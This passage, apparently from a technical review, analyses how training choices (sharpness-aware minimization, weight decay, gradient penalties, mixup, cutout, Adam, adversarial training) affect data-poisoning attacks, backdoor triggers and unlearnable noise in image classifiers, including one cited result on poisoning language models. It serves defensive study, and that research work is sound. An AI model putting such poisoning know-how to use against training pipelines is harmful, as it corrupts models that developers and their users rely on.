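Springer and colleagues attribute this to the uphill step, which spreads the updates more evenly over the training examples and slows the learning of features the model already represents well. Suppose the easy feature has a value of 3 and a last-layer weight of 1, while the hard feature has a value of 0.3 and a weight of 0.2. An uphill step of length 0.1 in these two weights reduces the easy feature's weight by about 10% and the hard feature's by 5%. These weights control how fast the earlier layers learn each feature, so learning slows more for the easy feature.

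Unlearnable noise is easier to learn than the image content, so we expect SAM to help the victim learn somewhat more from the content, as it did with ordinary error-minimizing noise. The improvement should be modest, because the victim's last layer can keep relying on the noise even if its internal representation improves. Springer and colleagues trained their simple classifiers on data in which the easy feature no longer predicted the hard one, but a victim that trains only on altered images has no such data.

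SAM's effect on a few unusual images is less clear. In *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023), Kim, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much CIFAR-100 models memorize each training image. The memorization score is the probability that a model classifies an image correctly when trained on it, minus the probability when trained without it. Compared with SGD, SAM raised the scores of many images with rare but meaningful features, such as tigers in water. It also increased the influence of training images with fairly high scores on predictions for test images.

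Training with SAM makes it easier to tell whether a given image was in the training set. In one of the strongest tests on CIFAR-10, an attacker who accepted one false alarm per thousand images identified 8.8% of the training images with SGD and 12.5% with SAM. The SAM models memorized more but were still slightly more accurate on new images.

Kim and colleagues explain the result with a linear model that fits its training data exactly. Suppose it must output 1 for a training example whose common feature and rare feature both equal 1. Across other inputs, the common feature has a variance of 4 and the rare one a variance of 1. The solution with the smallest weights gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Their model of SAM penalizes weights on high-variance features more heavily. With a penalty strength of 1, the weights become 0.29 for the common feature and 0.71 for the rare one, so the model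 depends more on the rare feature. The variance of the output on new inputs falls from 1.25 to 0.84.

A targeted attacker likewise needs a few unusual training images to determine the prediction for one test image. If SAM treats poisons the way it treats rare tigers, it shouldn't weaken the attack and might help it. The increases in targeted success, of 1.2 and 0.6 points, are in the expected direction but far too small to confirm this.

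Tang and Khanna's *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests the opposite. They analyze a small network trained on images that each consist of one patch with a real class feature and several patches of random noise. For an ordinary training image, SAM's uphill step switches off neurons that respond to the noise. The update can't reinforce those neurons, so the network learns the class feature without memorizing the noise.

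This protection disappears for images that the developer wants the model to forget. One way to remove their influence is to raise the loss on them while keeping the loss on other images low. Under this objective, SAM's uphill step leaves the noise-detecting neurons active on the images to be forgotten, and SAM memorizes their noise almost as much as SGD does. Whether SAM suppresses a pattern therefore depends on whether the objective raises or lowers the loss on the images that contain it.

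Training lowers the victim's loss on all its images, including the poisons. SAM should suppress a poison's pixel pattern if the pattern behaves like random noise. But the noise in the analysis is independent from image to image, whereas an attacker designs poison patterns to push the weights in a common direction. Unlearnable noise resembles independent noise even less because it predicts the label, so it is closer to a class feature.

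The balance between common and rare features can also change during training. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied linear networks in which each input feature has two weights and the model uses their product. Suppose the training data consists of one example with features (1, 2), and the two weights for each feature start out equal. Up to a common factor, the weights for feature i then grow at the rate:

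μᵢ(1 − ρμᵢ/n)

Here μᵢ is the feature's size, and n is the length of the gradient of the network's output. Under plain gradient descent, the rates are 1 and 2, so the larger feature always grows faster. Under SAM with ρ/n = 0.4, they are 0.6 and 0.4, so the smaller feature grows faster. As the weights grow, n increases and ρ/n falls. When ρ/n reaches 0.1, the rates are 0.9 and 1.6, and the larger feature grows faster again.

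If poisoned image classifiers behave the same way, a SAM victim could rely more on weak poison patterns early in training and less later. With unlearnable noise, the victim could learn from the picture at first and then turn to the stronger shortcut. In the table, "unusual images" means a small number of poisons, and "shortcut" means noise on every image that reveals the label. These predictions are extrapolations from experiments and theories about other data.

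| Explanation of SAM | Unusual images | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Delays high-loss images | Weaker early, little change later | Little change |
| Balances easy and hard features | More effect if they share a learnable feature | Less effect |
| Increases the influence of rare features | More effect | Less effect |
| Suppresses random noise | Less effect if their patterns act like noise | Little protection |
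| Learns minor features first | More effect early, less later | Less effect early, more later |

No single explanation accounts for all the measurements. The feature-based explanations fit the partial recovery from error-minimizing noise, and the influence of rare features fits the unchanged targeted attack. But that influence should also have strengthened the hidden-trigger backdoor, which was instead 12 points weaker. Noise suppression could explain the weaker backdoor, but it should also have weakened the targeted attack.

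A backdoor also has to work on many patched images, whereas a targeted attack has to change only one prediction. If SAM improves the features that identify the object, some patched images may keep their correct label despite the trigger. But better features could equally protect the image a targeted attack aims at, so this doesn't fully explain the difference either.

### Fine-tuning a poisoned model

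SAM can also help after a model has learned a backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned poisoned CIFAR-10 models on clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. Averaged over ten attacks, the attack success rate was 95.7% before fine-tuning, 38.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.5% after fine-tuning with SAM. Accuracy on clean images was about 92% with either kind of fine-tuning.

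Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor because the model already fits the clean images, so their gradients are small and barely change the weights. For the trigger blended into the whole image, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.7% to 82.2%, while fine-tuning with SAM lowered it to 4.9%. Zhu and colleagues found that the neurons responsible for a backdoor tend to have large weights, so they used the scale-adjusted form of SAM, which changes these neurons more than the others.

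In these experiments, fine-tuning with SAM on clean images reduced the weights of the backdoor neurons, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that SAM increased them. The difference probably comes from the data. Zhang and colleagues trained on images that contained the trigger, so responding to it lowered the loss, which it doesn't do on clean images. The success of this defense therefore doesn't imply that a victim trained with SAM on poisoned data from the start is safe.

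The method also requires clean images that the developer can trust. All ten attacks put their trigger in the training images, and the method might work less well against a hidden-trigger backdoor, or against an attacker who controls the training and places the backdoor in a flat region.

### Training the surrogate with SAM as well

He et al. trained victims with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) but crafted their poisons on surrogates with ordinary training. The SAM victims may resist the backdoor only because their training differs from the surrogate's. Data augmentation had a similar effect on gradient matching, which succeeded less often when only the victim used augmentation and recovered most of that loss once the attacker used it too.

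A two-by-two experiment could test this by training surrogates and victims with either SGD or SAM. If the mismatch between surrogate and victim training is the problem, poisons from a SAM surrogate should regain most of the lost 12 points against SAM victims and work less well against SGD victims. If SAM surrogates lead the attacker to features that many networks share, their poisons should work better on both kinds of victim. If SAM makes victims more resistant, SAM victims should resist poisoning better than SGD victims whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

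A SAM surrogate wouldn't replace SAPA. The surrogate is trained on clean data, so there is no reason to expect its attack loss to be flat for a label that the attacker chooses later. Researchers could run the experiment with and without SAPA to see whether the effects of the two methods add up or overlap.

Such an experiment would need more repetitions than the existing ones to detect a partial recovery. If each of the four success rates had an error of about 2.4 points, the estimated benefit of matching the training methods would have an error of about 4.8 points. That is precise enough to detect a full recovery of 12 points, but not a recovery of 6 points.

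## Victims with different weight decay or other regularization

Weight decay is much more common than SAM, and developers choose its strength to suit their own data. An attacker therefore has to expect the victim's weight decay to differ from the surrogate's. Linear regression shows how this difference could weaken a poison.

### A weak poison in ridge regression

For plain gradient descent, the ridge penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² amounts to weight decay. If the training inputs are uncorrelated along different directions, the loss splits into a separate term for each direction. For a direction with coefficient θ, the term is, up to a constant:

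½sθ² − cθ + ½λθ²

The strength s is the sum of the squared input values along the direction, and c is the sum of those values multiplied by their labels. The slope, (s + λ)θ − c, is zero at:

θ = c/(s + λ)

Suppose 100 training examples labeled 1 carry a real signal of size 1, so that s = c = 100. A single poison, also labeled 1, carries a pattern of size 1 along another direction, so that s = c = 1. Without a penalty, both coefficients are 1. With λ = 1, the signal's coefficient falls to 0.99 and the poison's to 0.5.

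A regularization penalty can determine whether a poisoning attack works. If, without the penalty, a target's real features contribute −0.8 to the output and the poison's pattern contributes 1, the output is 0.2 and the target gets the attacker's label. If the penalty shrinks those contributions to −0.79 and 0.5, the output is −0.29 and the target keeps its correct label.

The penalty has more effect when the pixel budget is tight. It reduces the contribution of a full-size pattern from 1 to 0.5, but if the pattern is half the size, both in training and on the target, the contribution falls to 0.2. The attacker can counter this by adding more poisons, and ten copies of the full-size pattern raise the coefficient to 0.91.

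Unlearnable noise appears on all 100 examples, so its direction has s = c = 100 and the penalty shrinks it no more than it shrinks the signal. In practice, the noise and the signal predict the same labels on the same images, so they share the weight. The penalty then favors the feature with the larger values, which needs less weight to produce the same output. If the noise is twice as large as the signal, it supplies 80% of the output under a very small penalty. Weight decay should therefore weaken the effect of a few odd samples but have little effect on unlearnable examples.

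None of this involves flatness. The training loss has curvature s along each direction with or without the penalty, and the penalized loss is sharper, with curvature s + λ. Because the penalized loss has a single minimum, an attacker who knows λ and the data can calculate the victim's final weights exactly.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, extends the calculation to kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between examples and serves there as a model of very wide networks. If m nearly identical poisons with the label y dominate the prediction at a test point, they shift the output by:

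k₀ym/(nλ + km)

Here n is the number of training examples, k₀ is the similarity between the poisons and the test point, and k is the similarity of the poisons to each other. The penalty protects well against a few poisons but poorly against many. With k₀ = k = y = 1 and nλ = 10, one poison shifts the output by 0.09, ten by 0.5 and 90 by 0.9.

### Learning the penalty under attack

The right λ depends on how much poison the data contains, which the developer doesn't know. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023), the developer chooses λ to minimize the loss on a small set of trusted examples, while the attacker chooses poisons to maximize the same loss. The attacker knows everything, including the trusted examples, and wants to raise the overall error.

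They tested logistic regression and networks with two hidden layers on two-class problems, such as telling handwritten zeros from eights. Each problem had 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted images, and the attacker poisoned up to 35% of the training images. Without a penalty, the attacks raised the test error sharply. For logistic regression, a penalty tuned on clean data before the attack did little better. A very large fixed penalty made the models robust but less accurate on clean data. The learned penalty prevented most of the rise in error under attack and most of the loss of accuracy on clean data, and it helped the networks more than it helped logistic regression.

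The learned λ rose with the share of poisons and then leveled off, as the ridge formula would suggest. Once poisons make up 35% of the data, their direction is no longer weak. If the poison has s = 35 and the signal has s = 65, setting λ = 35 halves the poison's coefficient but also shrinks the signal's by 35%.

The method depends on the trusted data, because if the developer tuned λ by cross-validation on the poisoned set, the validation data would contain poisons too. Even trusted data may not help against a targeted attack, a case Carnerero-Cano and colleagues leave to future work. An attack that changes the label the model assigns to one photograph barely affects the loss on 500 others, so that loss gives the developer no reason to raise λ.

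*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) found a similar trade-off between robustness and accuracy for an attack with a different aim. The attacker tries to shrink the range of pixel changes within which a classifier's prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. Retraining with a large weight penalty made ordinarily trained victims hard to poison, but it cut clean accuracy on the attacked class from 99% to 92%.

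### Normalization undoes the shrinking

The ridge argument assumes that shrinking a coefficient worsens the fit to the training data. In many deep networks, however, shrinking all the weights of a normalized layer doesn't change the function, so the penalty can fall without worsening the fit or weakening the poison's effect.

Smaller weights change how fast such a layer learns, because halving the weights doubles the gradient. If the weights and the gradient both have length 1, an update with a step size of 0.1 moves the weights by 10% of their length. If the weights are twice as long, the gradient is half as long, and the same step size moves the weights by only 2.5%. Halving the weights therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the step size. Researchers call η/‖w‖² the effective learning rate, where η is the step size and w is the layer's weights.

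This account is exact only if every layer is normalized, and a ResNet-18's final layer isn't. The ridge argument may still apply to that layer. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) offer a broader explanation for image classifiers in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* Weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the training loss from falling to zero while the step size is large. The gradients of small batches then stay noisy, and the noise steers training towards weights that can shift slightly with less effect on the outputs.

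Their experiments support parts of this. ResNet-18 networks trained with weight decay still reached zero training error, so decay doesn't stop a victim from fitting poisoned images. Runs that ended with the same training loss and weight norm had different test errors if their step sizes had differed, so weight norm alone doesn't determine test error. On TinyImageNet, test error depended mainly on the product of step size and decay rate, and was lowest when the product was about 0.005.

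D'Angelo and colleagues confirm the simpler account for language models, that weight decay acts by changing the effective learning rate. They trained a small GPT-2 without weight decay, using a step-size schedule that copied the effective learning rate of a run with decay, and the two runs' training curves matched.

If weight decay acts mostly through the learning rate, its effect on poisons may be small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), attacks needed about the same number of poisoned batches to succeed at a larger learning rate, although the results were noisier.

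Weight decay can also affect flatness, but how much depends on the architecture. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable where the loss has a curvature above 2/η, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the last. During training, the largest curvature tends to rise to about this limit and stay there. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that weight decay slows the rise. In a fully connected network with η = 0.02, strong enough decay made the curvature settle at about 80 instead of the limit of 100. In convolutional networks, which most poisoning experiments use, the curvature still settled near the limit, and weight decay only made it fluctuate less.

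These tests used the full training set of 5,000 images for each gradient, so the results may not apply to a victim trained on small batches. But they suggest that step size affects a convolutional victim's final curvature more than weight decay does.

### When surrogate and victim use different decay

*MetaPoison* comes closest to a direct test. The attacker made poisons for ten bird photographs on surrogates without weight decay or data augmentation, then trained 30 victims per photograph with other regularizers, step sizes and batch sizes. The poisons were robust overall, though augmentation and large changes in step size or batch size reduced success somewhat. The paper doesn't single out weight decay as harmful. The network used normalization, so a small effect of decay would fit the argument above.

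The test covers only one direction, from surrogates without weight decay to victims with it. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) also found that weight decay didn't weaken an attack, while a higher learning rate cut the attack's success on sentiment classification to 65%. However, that attacker tampers with a pretrained model's weights instead of the training data, and the decay rate was only 0.00001, which is too small to expect much effect.

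No study appears to have varied weight decay for both the surrogate and the victim in gradient matching, Sleeper Agent or SAPA. A good experiment would train surrogates and victims at four decay rates each, including zero, and test all 16 combinations on the same targets, with several victims per target. If the ridge argument is right, stronger decay in the victim should lower attack success whatever the surrogate's rate, especially with few poisons or a small pixel budget. If the mismatch itself is the problem, success should be highest when the two rates match.

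Two additions would help identify the mechanism. Researchers could vary the victim's step size and decay rate while keeping their product fixed. If the poison's success also stayed fixed, decay would be acting through the noise in training. They could also apply decay only to the final layer, where the ridge argument is most likely to hold.

For SAPA, the experiment should also include a version with the radius scaled to the weights, since a fixed radius shifts the weights by a different relative amount at each decay rate.

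### A penalty on pixel gradients

Granziol's own experiments with deep networks vary a different penalty, which discourages the loss from changing quickly with the pixels:

L + (κ/2)‖∇ₓL‖²

The gradient is with respect to the input x, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. In linear regression, the penalty amounts to a larger λ. In other models, it mainly suppresses abrupt changes in prediction between similar images, which a small trigger depends on. Granziol proves that in kernel regression the penalty also worsens the fit to the training data.

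The theory explains why a backdoor can be hard to find from curvature over the pixels. For a common kernel, that curvature grows with the square of both the poison's effect and the distance between the poisons and the triggered test image. At a distance of a tenth of the kernel's length scale, the poisons keep 99.5% of their greatest possible effect but add very little curvature. If the network represents a triggered image almost like the poisons, it can therefore misclassify the image without leaving a visible sharp region.

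In the main experiments, the attacker stamped an L-shaped mark on some training images and changed their labels. The table gives results, in percent, for a 110-layer residual network trained with data augmentation on a dataset containing about 2% poisons.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
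| 30,000 | 79.2 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 6.6 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

With the strongest penalty, the backdoor almost disappeared after 90 epochs but worked 71% of the time after 450. That result is hard to reconcile with Granziol's description of the combination of penalty and augmentation as producing the first known networks immune to data poisoning. Longer training slightly improved the trade-off between accuracy and attack success. At about 79% accuracy, the attack succeeded 70.7% of the time after 450 epochs and 72.0% after 90.

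Linear regression suggests why a backdoor might return as training continues. After t steps of size α from zero, gradient descent without a penalty has learned a fraction 1 − (1 − αs)ᵗ of each coefficient, where s is the curvature of the loss in that coefficient's direction. With α = 0.005, 200 steps are enough to learn nearly all of the signal (s = 100) but only 63% of the weak poison (s = 1). After 1,000 steps, the model has learned 99% of the poison too. Early stopping therefore protects in much the same way as a ridge penalty, but the protection fades if training continues. A ridge penalty with λ = 1 would hold the poison's coefficient to half its unpenalized value however long training lasted.

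Targeted gradient matching instead weakens with longer training, as the comparison of 40 and 160 epochs showed. Its target isn't in the training set, so fitting the poisons more closely doesn't necessarily move the target towards the attacker's label. The backdoor results also involve no surrogate, so they don't show whether the penalty affects transfer.

### Mixup, cutout and Adam

He et al. didn't vary weight decay, but they tested poisons from an ordinary surrogate on victims trained with other methods. Each cell of the table gives the result for the ordinary attack first and SAPA second, both as percentages.

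| Victim's training | Success of targeted attack | Success of backdoor | Clean accuracy under error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 73.1 / 80.1 | 91.8 / 97.1 | 21.2 / 10.9 |
| Adam | 80.2 / 85.4 | 92.3 / 97.7 | 19.7 / 10.4 |
| Cutout | 82.4 / 90.3 | 97.8 / 100.0 | 22.6 / 11.2 |
| Mixup | 58.4 / 65.5 | 69.7 / 76.5 | 40.8 / 36.7 |

Mixup was the only one of these changes that protected against all three attacks. If the standard errors resemble those in the main results, the 14.7-point drop in targeted success is about three standard errors, and the drop in the backdoor's success is about seven. SAPA kept an advantage of about seven points in both cases.

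Mixup probably reduces the poison's success by diluting its perturbation. Blending a poison equally with another image halves the perturbation from 16/255 to 8/255, a budget at which gradient matching succeeded only 35.4% of the time. Mixup's proportions vary from pair to pair, so a success rate between those at the two budgets is plausible.

Unlearnable noise should survive blending better. An image blended equally from a cat and a dog carries half of each class's noise and is labeled half cat and half dog, so the noise still predicts the label. That fits the partial recovery to 40.8%, although the size of the recovery is uncertain because Wang and colleagues measured only 17.79% with mixup on the same type of noise.

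Cutout seems to have helped the attacker, raising targeted success by 9.3 points and backdoor success by 6.0, each nearly two standard errors. Perhaps a victim trained on partly blanked images relies more on small details, and a pixel pattern spread over the image survives when part of it is blank. Random crops and flips reduced the success of poisons made with an unaugmented surrogate, so augmentation doesn't consistently help or hurt the attacker.

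Adam gave no protection either. The 7.1-point rise in targeted success is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. But a developer's choice of optimizer can matter when comparing attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that feature collision and convex polytope were originally tested only on victims pretrained with Adam.

Unlearnable examples also remained effective under different optimizers and step-size schedules. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) tested plain SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam, each with three ways of lowering the step size. Over the nine combinations, a ResNet-18 averaged 23.0% accuracy with error-minimizing noise and 12.2% with autoregressive noise, which needs no surrogate model. The spread for error-minimizing noise was 7.2 points, so the choice of optimizer and schedule made some difference but did not restore normal accuracy.

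He et al. trained victims for 500 epochs and, separately, with a cyclical step size. SAPA's backdoor and unlearnable noise stayed effective and outperformed the ordinary versions. They left out the targeted attack because it either succeeds or fails on a single model. This leaves a gap, since the targeted attack is the one that longer training seems to weaken.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training did far more against unlearnable examples than mixup. It raised the victim's accuracy from 21.2% to 82.0% with ordinary error-minimizing noise, and from 10.9% to 73.2% with SAPA's version. With error-maximizing noise, adversarially trained victims reached 80.3% on the ordinary version and 72.5% on SAPA's. Adversarial training itself lowers accuracy on clean data from about 95% to 85%, so ordinary noise lowered these victims' accuracy by only a few more points, while SAPA's noise lowered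 it by about 12.

SAPA's advantage matters more here than under ordinary training, because the gap of about eight points is between two models that someone might use.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) also defends against targeted attacks, using an adapted form of adversarial training that exposes the network to simulated poisons while it trains. Against gradient matching, the defense cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 0% and the network's accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%. Against *MetaPoison*, it cut the success rate from 69.5% to 10%. The standard errors imply about 20 trials per attack, so gradient matching's true success rate under the defense could still be around 10%. The defense also increased training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours.

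### Flatness or different data

The two most protective methods, mixup and adversarial training, change the images that the victim trains on. The random pixel noise that stopped gradient matching also changes them. SAM, which directly optimizes for flatness, protected less than mixup against all three attacks. Adversarial training can make the loss sharper over the weights, at least in logistic regression.

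This pattern favors the simpler explanation that these methods damage the poison's pixel pattern. It doesn't rule out flatness as a cause, because mixup could also flatten the loss, and He and colleagues don't report the sharpness of the victims in this comparison.

A researcher who knows which images are poisoned could separate the two effects. One group of victims would apply mixup only to the clean images, leaving the poison's pattern at full strength. A second group would apply it only to the poisons, blending them with clean images. If the attack failed only in the second group, dilution would be enough to explain the protection. If it also failed in the first, mixup would have to be changing how the victim learns, and it would then be worth measuring whether the attack loss Q is flatter or sharper in those victims.
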